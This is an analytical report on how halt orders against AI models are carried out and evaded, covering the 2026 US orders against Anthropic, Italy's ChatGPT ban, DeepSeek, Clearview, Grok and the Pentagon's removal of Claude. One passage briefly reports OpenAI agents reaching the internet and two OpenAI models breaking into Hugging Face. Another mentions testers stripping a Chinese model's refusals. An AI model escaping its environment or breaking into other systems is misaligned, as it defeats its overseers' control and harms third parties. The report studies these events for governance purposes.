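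The legal instrument is an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular dealings. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China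 and Russia.

Mayer Brown describes several ways in which this was new:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which would be odd if it already had that power.
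- A rule about the spies of particular countries became a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

The firm grants that what Mythos can reportedly do gave the finding of risk some factual basis. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said there had been no interagency review and that such letters did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

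The government has given little public evidence of the danger. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but the department has not published that evaluation. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic says it reproduced the Amazon findings with several weaker models, including one from China. It says all of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the one demonstration of an attack. If this is right, anyone who wanted that help could still get it from other models on 13 June, though the order did end the use it covered.

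### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and sent technical staff to Washington. It did not go to court, although it was already suing over a Pentagon decision to treat it as a supply chain risk. It had good reason to prefer talks because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which made *G*, the harm from angering the government, very large. Its other models were still earning money, and it expected to have the two models back within days, so the loss from obeying looked small.

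Instead, a customer sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion argued that no existing export category covered cloud-hosted models and that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case once its access came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court ruled on whether the order was valid.

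On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick let organizations on an attached list use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the department cared mostly about who had access, since it could name the users of Mythos 5 but not the general public.

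Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the clause that lets the department reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", or if the company breaks its commitments. The firm points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Its lawyers had represented Legion, so they are not neutral, but other reports agree on the letter's terms.

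Anthropic also changed the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought that of the old ones too, the new classifier probably wasn't the main reason the order ended. The government attributed the ending more to the company's conduct. In September Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

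Covered use stopped almost completely during the order, which lasted 18 days. If use would otherwise have been steady, the order stopped about 5% of a year's use. On 12 June 2027, none of the covered use will be stopped unless the department reimposes the controls. The order didn't necessarily fail, since the government got commitments it had wanted and didn't have before.

### OpenAI's delayed release

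While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a limited preview at the government's request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), where it also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

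This was not strictly a halt request, because the public was not yet using the product, but it is still useful to compare it with the request that Anthropic had turned down two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, and that the review programme, which an executive order of 2 June calls voluntary, is voluntary in name only. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the programme.

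The threat very likely mattered, but the timing is the only direct evidence that it did. The two companies also had different things to lose by complying. OpenAI gave up 13 days of general sales of a product nobody had yet bought, and could keep selling its older models. Anthropic would have had to take a product away from its customers on 90 minutes' notice, for a reason it says nobody had explained.

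### Italy and ChatGPT

The best-studied order against an AI service dates from 30 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, the model's false statements about real people, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

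By the next day, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy, while keeping it available elsewhere, and offered refunds to Italian subscribers. The order depended on users' location, so OpenAI could comply with a geographic block, which it could put in place immediately. The order to Anthropic depended on nationality, so the smallest halt the company could safely carry out was global.

In mid-April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI had expanded its privacy information, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. It put off building a system to verify ages, which the Garante had asked for by September.

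The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study what happens when people suddenly lose such a tool. Their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared Italian developers with those in other European countries before and after the ban, to separate the ban's effect from anything that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, so the loss over the whole ban was equivalent to about one working day.

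They also looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. To estimate what would have happened without the ban, they built a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures tracked Italy's. Use of tools for evading blocks rose significantly above that estimate. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways around the ban, and that the time they spent doing so explained the short dip in output.

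*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* replaced this paper in 2024. It uses a larger sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their work as well as its quantity. The halving no longer appears in the results. Less experienced Italian developers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on the chatbot's wrong answers, though this is a guess. Whatever the explanation, the 50% figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of losing ChatGPT.

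The finding on evasion is sturdier because it comes from the search and Tor data, not from the coding data that gave different answers. But it doesn't give a value for *w*, because it shows only that more people in Italy used evasion tools than would have otherwise, not what fraction of Italy's ChatGPT users they were. A person who searches for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, may never install one. Some former users will also have switched, lawfully, to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same family of models and stayed available.

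Rates of evasion probably depend on how long a block lasts and how much people need the service. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it. If a chatbot that people now use for their work every day were blocked, many more of them would look for a VPN, though others would switch to free alternatives instead.

### DeepSeek and Clearview AI

OpenAI had no office in Italy in 2023, but it had paying Italian customers and plans for the European market, so a fine of 4% of turnover was a real threat. A company with no assets and little revenue in a country may doubt that the authorities there will ever collect a fine. For such a company, *p* in the inequality is close to zero, so the size of *F* hardly matters.

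The Garante met this problem in January 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot had just become popular worldwide. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

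The app left the stores before the order, so the order can't have caused its removal, though the questions two days earlier may have. As with TikTok in the United States, the removal stopped only new downloads, and DeepSeek's website reportedly still worked from Italy. Anyone could also download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them without the company, and no order to DeepSeek could undo that.

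DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea a few weeks later. It appointed a local representative, acknowledged that it had not fully considered the country's privacy law, and suspended new downloads in mid-February on the privacy regulator's recommendation. Existing users kept the service throughout, and downloads resumed at the end of April after DeepSeek had made changes. That it followed a recommendation in South Korea after refusing a binding order in Italy suggests that a foreign provider's obedience depends partly on whether it wants that market. DeepSeek may also have learned from the Italian episode.

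Clearview AI, an American company, has resisted for far longer. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that matches a face against them. In November 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, gave it two months to stop collecting images of people in France without a legal basis and to delete those it had. Clearview did not respond. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million, plus €100,000 for each day of further delay. In May 2023 the CNIL claimed another €5.2 million because Clearview had still sent no proof of compliance.

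Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. With the French penalties, the total is €95.7 million. The company says it has no place of business or customers in the European Union and so is not subject to EU privacy law. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. As far as is known, Clearview has paid none of the fines. The Dutch authority has said it is looking into whether the company's directors are personally liable, presumably because they may want to travel to Europe even if the company has no presence there.

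Clearview does obey some limits. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in an Illinois court by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. An Illinois judge can enforce that agreement against a company with offices and customers in the country. The fines and the settlement concern the same company and photographs, so Clearview probably responded differently mostly because of enforcement, although a settlement also contains only terms that the company was willing to accept.

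European orders to Clearview are also harder to enforce than orders to withdraw a chatbot. An authority can ask app stores or internet providers to block a chatbot, but it has nothing to block when a company copies photographs from public websites and searches them on computers in another country.

### Blocking Grok from outside

Some governments block a service themselves instead of waiting for the provider to act. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real women and children, many of which appeared on his social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week. Domestic internet providers carried out the blocks, so the governments did not need xAI's agreement.

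They also left a large gap, because people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok through X, which stayed open. A VPN would get around the block too. xAI meanwhile limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the end of January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after the company made commitments. Regulators in Britain and the European Union were also pressing xAI over the images, so its changes can't be attributed to the three blocks alone.

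| Case | Time to respond | What stopped | Known leakage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | 4 hours 38 minutes after the order | Both models, for everyone in the world | None reported | Lifted after 18 days, on conditions |
| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 (request before release) | Before launch | General release, but not use by approved partners | None reported | General release 13 days later |
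| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | By the next day | Use from Italian network addresses | VPNs and Tor, amount unknown | Back after four weeks, with changes |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | App left the stores a day before the order | New downloads | Installed apps, the website, downloaded weights | Companies denied that the law applied to them |
| Clearview, France, 2021 | No proof of compliance after 18 months | Nothing, as far as is known | All of it | €25.2 million in penalties |
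| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Blocked by the state | Grok's own site and app | Grok inside X, VPNs | Restored after about two to three weeks |

For a hosted model whose provider is within reach, *s* and *c* are both practically 1. Among the earlier cases, only the grounded 737 MAX comes as close. When Anthropic stopped serving the models to everyone, *w* was about zero because there was no service left to reach through a VPN. For any block that covers only one country, *w* is above zero, but nobody has measured by how much.

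These cases are much weaker evidence of how long a stricter order would last. The US government and the Garante each wanted changes that the company could make in a few weeks, so the company lost little by obeying and could then return to the market. A company ordered to withdraw its main model permanently, or until somebody solves an open safety problem, would have no such way to return. Anthropic had a serious legal argument that it did not use, but under such an order it would have had every reason to go to court.

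## Orders to customers to stop using an AI model

The US government told its staff and suppliers to stop using Anthropic's models fifteen weeks before its export order took Fable 5 offline. An order to customers doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but each customer has to find every place where the model runs and replace it. Many civilian agencies cut off chat access within days. The military, which had built Claude, Anthropic's family of models, into software it was using in a war, took more than seven months to comply.

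The dispute was over contract terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used its own version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, gives the history. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person approving each strike. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

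On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and said it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

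### Chat access ended within days

Civilian agencies began to act that evening. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The entries below come from the court's ruling, FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, and a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026).

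| Agency | Use of Claude | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries and drafting, still in a trial phase | Blocked access on 27 February |
| State Department | The model behind StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Announced a switch to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 2 March |
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Announced the end on 2 March and removed the models that week |
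| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Disabled access "temporarily" and told staff to plan for alternatives but change nothing yet |
| Veterans Affairs | Claude for Government, and a cybersecurity tool from another company | Suspended Claude for Government on 3 March until further guidance |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one a pilot and one only planned | Ended some access and promised to meet the six-month deadline |

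The judge, Rita Lin, found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to their use of the model, most of them within hours of the president's post. She found that five others, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, had taken steps towards compliance but had not made a final decision.

Agencies can easily stop using a chatbot because they can block its website at the firewall, as the Department of Homeland Security planned to do, and staff can open a rival chatbot the same afternoon. The Treasury said its engineers had switched easily to products from OpenAI and Google, though it was unlikely to report difficulties when its own secretary had just announced the ban. The State Department's StateChat already ran on several models, and a source there told FedScoop that the ban had vindicated that design.

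Nobody knows how much civilian use ended. FedScoop read the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. That is almost certainly an undercount, because the inventories leave out national security uses and most research, and some entries name only the cloud company that supplies a model. The Treasury's inventory doesn't mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. The cybersecurity tool at Veterans Affairs came from a company called Andesite AI, which ran Claude through Amazon's cloud. Suspending the department's own access to Claude would not necessarily have affected the tool, and the department did not answer questions about its plans.

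The civilian ban was also short. On 26 March, 27 days after the president's post, Lin issued an injunction that stopped the agencies from carrying it out. Her later ruling cites news reports that NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April. It is unclear how many of the other agencies restored Claude.

### Seven months at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's formal determination is dated 3 March. On 5 March, the Pentagon announced that Anthropic and its products were a supply chain risk "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026). The same day, its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September.

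Military users could not have stopped immediately. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June the department was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

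On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that all the work on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven is military intelligence and targeting software from the data company Palantir, and it had included Claude.

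The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude completely, according to *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026). Several sources told the BBC that Claude had stayed in use until the beginning of October, including in operations against Iran, according to a longer summary of the report, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026).

That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of Maven. If Stanley was talking about Maven in March, and "months ago" in September means at least two, the system switched between mid-April and mid-July, seven weeks to four and a half months after the president's post. The BBC's sources would then have been describing another system in the last 10%. Alternatively, Michael may have meant that replacements were available in Maven while some units kept using Claude. Michael had an interest in making the removal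 look easy because he wrote the memo that justified the designation, and the BBC's sources are anonymous. Seven months is therefore a fair figure for the military as a whole, but Maven may have taken less time.

### What had to be replaced

A chat user who loses Claude has to learn another chatbot. When a model is part of a larger system, replacing it may require changing the instructions the surrounding software sends and how that software uses the answers. According to 吳, a former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing a model after integration is painful.

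The replacement also has to be allowed onto classified networks. According to the court's ruling, cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations each time the military receives a new Claude model. In the evaluations, they give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably go through something similar. Testing can't start until the supplier has agreed terms with the Pentagon.

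The Pentagon had also made itself dependent on a single model, which Michael called a mistake no matter which company made the model. The State Department could switch StateChat to another model over a weekend because it had planned to use more than one.

The Pentagon also got Claude through contractors such as Palantir. Under the March memo, officials had to write the ban into all current and future contracts. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer products they were already selling to the government.

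Removing a model completely by a deadline is harder than removing most of it, just as few planes comply with every directive at once. If the military ran Claude in 20 systems, and each had an independent 90% chance of being ready by 1 September, the chance that all 20 were ready would be about 12%. Michael's figure of 90% a few days after the deadline is roughly what a competent migration might achieve, though he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or something else.

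Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not dispute this in court. An order to the provider, like the one in June, would therefore have stopped new deliveries but left the installed models running.

### The claim that nothing was lost

On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). In September, Michael had said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

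Palantir sells the system, and Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving its commercial growth, so he is not a neutral source. Neither man gave any measurements. The claim could still be true. If each unit kept Claude until its replacement worked, the switch would have taken longer but had little effect on operations. The analysts 吳 quoted had a slightly different worry, that the military would lose experience and flexibility by removing a mature tool and starting again.

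Sankar's figures may explain why the military would not have wanted a gap between AI models. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar has a commercial interest in the comparison, and it concerns AI in general, not Claude specifically. But if it is even roughly right, the military could not realistically have gone back to the old method during a war while it tested a new model.

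Some use may also have moved outside the government's systems. An unnamed official told Vincent that they pay for Claude privately and do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users can't build agents or connect the AI to their email. If any of that home use is official work, it is a workaround that removing Claude from government networks won't stop.

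### Contractors

Hegseth's post also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed this. The designation itself covered only procurement for national security systems.

Contractors reacted before any court had ruled. An investor at J2 Ventures, which backs defence startups, told CNBC that ten of its companies had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). The companies seem to have dropped Claude only for defence work, which is close to what the law could require and much less than Hegseth had demanded.

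Others did more than the law required. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA, which is not a military agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. For most contractors a rival model would work nearly as well, so *π* in the earlier inequality was small, while *G* was all their business with the Pentagon. The district court noted that the department could enforce even an unlawful ban by quietly declining to give a company its next contract.

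### Two courts and one migration

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. On 27 August, the day the president's six months ran out, Lin ruled for the company on the first designation. The law behind it deals with adversaries who might secretly sabotage a military system, and she held that it doesn't fit a supplier who argues openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires, such as explaining why milder measures would not work. By then the government had backed away from its original concern that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and argued that a future version might be poisoned. Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish the company for publicly criticizing the government.

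On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings differ on the government's motives, but they concern different laws, so one designation can be void while the other stands.

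Neither ruling seems to have changed what the Pentagon did. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a week after Lin's decision, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was right, because the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the second designation. A week after that statement, he reported that the migration was 90% complete, and little remained to be migrated when the appeals court ruled in his favour.

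This isn't evidence that the Pentagon defied a court, because both the March injunction and the August ruling left it free to choose its AI suppliers. It may not have broken a binding deadline either. The 180-day order rested at least partly on the first designation, which the injunction had suspended, so by September the deadline may have been only the department's own plan.

The March injunction had more effect elsewhere. When government lawyers argued that Anthropic had suffered little because agencies had not terminated its federal contracts, Lin answered that her injunction was the reason. Customers who had stopped only because of the order could go back once it was suspended, but the Pentagon wanted to leave and continued to do so. Whether an order survives (*q*) therefore matters much less when the customer wants to stop anyway.

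### When the issuer is also the user

An organization can't credibly threaten itself, so it may not fully obey its own order, even though it has no reason to sue and can't hide anything from the authority. When the Pentagon was still running Claude after its 1 September deadline, it faced no penalty (*F* was zero) and could announce a new date.

The government also designed the order to suit its own needs. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of military operations. Yet the military, which was using Claude in operations in Iran, got six months to stop, while agencies that barely used it had to stop at once. If officials had feared such interference above all, they would have removed Claude from those operations first.

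One explanation, close to Lin's view, is that officials didn't believe the warning. She pointed out that days before the ban Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude, and that Michael emailed the company on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say a deal was "very close". The explanation most favourable to the government is that the danger came from new versions, so keeping an installed model for a few months was fairly safe. But the ruling also cites reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying a new Anthropic model, Mythos, in April. The department was supposed to be removing the old models at the time, and it is unclear whether the agency had stopped using Mythos by October.

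Dependence on Claude explains the delay whether or not officials believed the warning. An official who believed it might still have decided that losing Claude overnight was more dangerous than keeping it. The appeals court's majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, and an immediate ban could have had the same effect.

Sankar says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with publicly downloadable models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers choose among them. Removing any one of these should be quicker next time, as it was at the State Department. An order to stop using all of them would be much harder to follow, because the military could replace Claude only by buying from Anthropic's competitors.

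## Which parts of an AI deployment an order can reach

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but it could not reach the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed on its own systems. How much of an AI model's use a halt order can end therefore depends on whose computers are running it. A model can be in several of the places below at once, and an order that stops it in one may not stop it in the others.

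| Where the model is | Who can stop it | How quickly | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own servers | The provider | Under five hours in June 2026 | Anyone with an account gets an error |
| Cloud companies that resell it | The cloud company, often at the provider's request | The same day in June 2026 | The same, for accounts the observer can use |
| A customer's closed network | The customer | Seven months at the Pentagon | Nothing directly |
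| Products built on the model | The product's maker | Almost at once, or up to six months | Often not even which model is inside |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever holds the file | Minutes, if the holder wants to | Downloads from public sites, but not use |
| A training run in progress | The developer or the owner of the chips | Minutes | A large data centre, but not what it is computing |

### Servers run by the provider or a cloud company

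Outsiders can check compliance most easily on the provider's own servers. Willison's script could record when access to Fable 5 ended because the model was open to the public, but hardly anyone outside the selected partners could have tested whether Mythos 5 was still running.

Suppose a provider says it has withdrawn a model but 1% of its customers still have access. If 100 customers picked at random try the model, there is a 37% chance that all of them get an error and the gap goes unnoticed. With 500 customers, the chance is below 1%. But testing from outside can't detect use by the provider's own staff.

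Internal use is also hard for the company itself to track. According to a September 2026 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet. Sanders wants to restrict the industry and describes the incident in alarming terms. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

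A cloud company that resells a model can cut it off as fast as the developer can, as Amazon did in June at Anthropic's request. The developer has much less influence when the model is open-weight, because a cloud company can then run it without the developer's help. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the computers of US service providers. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, Airbnb's versions would keep working. An authority that wanted to stop them would have to order Airbnb or those service providers to act.

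### Closed networks and products

On a closed network, only the customer can remove the model, and outsiders depend on what the customer tells them. For example, nobody outside the Pentagon could verify by testing when Claude was removed from its systems.

Outsiders may not know which model a product is built on. Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding tool that two House committee chairmen said has more than one million daily users (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*). It built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). An order against Moonshot's model would cover Composer 2 only if it also covered derived models, and the authority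 would have to know that Composer 2 was one of them.

Replacing the model can take anywhere from almost no time to six months. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 on computing for each. It said that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash was under investigation and had a reason to make replacement sound easy, but its longest estimate is close to the seven months the Pentagon needed.

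### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest to reach. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download the weights without dealing with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, although Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts.

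Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, according to the chairmen. Downloads don't measure use, because automated systems can download the same model many times, and a single download can serve a million customers or go unused. The committees also studied only three companies, which they called illustrative, so nobody can derive a national figure from the report.

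Estimates of how long removal would take are also uncertain. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarized the chairmen's warning as saying that removal could take several years and billions of dollars. In the chairmen's foreword, however, the "years" refer to earlier foreign technology, such as network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. For AI models, the chairmen wrote that replacement "can take months of work", which fits DoorDash's answer. They also argued that tracing every adapted and renamed copy of a model is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

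Both estimates may be right, depending on whether they describe one company or the whole economy. A company that knows what it runs can replace software without sending workers up masts. Replacement across the economy could plausibly take years, because many firms have bought products without knowing which model they contain. The chairmen recommend a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. This list would make an order much easier to follow, but only for firms that keep it honestly.

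In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos of faces for training face recognition, amid criticism that the people in it had not consented. Two years later Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University found that it and DukeMTMC, another dataset withdrawn in 2019, were still available through copies and derived datasets. Researchers had used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals.

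In the second case, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then removed them within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the model and posted it again, as its licence allowed. Neither withdrawal followed a halt order, and the people with copies had no duty to delete them, so a legal ban might work better. But the number of copies of a model can rise after its publisher withdraws it, whereas the number of units of a physical product can only fall once the maker stops production.

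An order to make an open-weight model safer would have the same problem. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, trained its newest model to refuse dangerous cyber requests, and it refused about 95% of them. Testers cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to the chairmen's report. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could add a new safeguard to Fable 5 for every user at once.

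An order could still reach some use of these models. The largest ones need expensive servers, so much of the heavy use is probably at cloud companies and large firms, which have lawyers and can be ordered to stop. Users also tend to move to newer models, so if an order prevented new releases, use of the old weights might shrink even if nobody retrieved the files, though the people most determined to keep them would be the last to move.

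### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may also request lesser measures, such as steps to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*). Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

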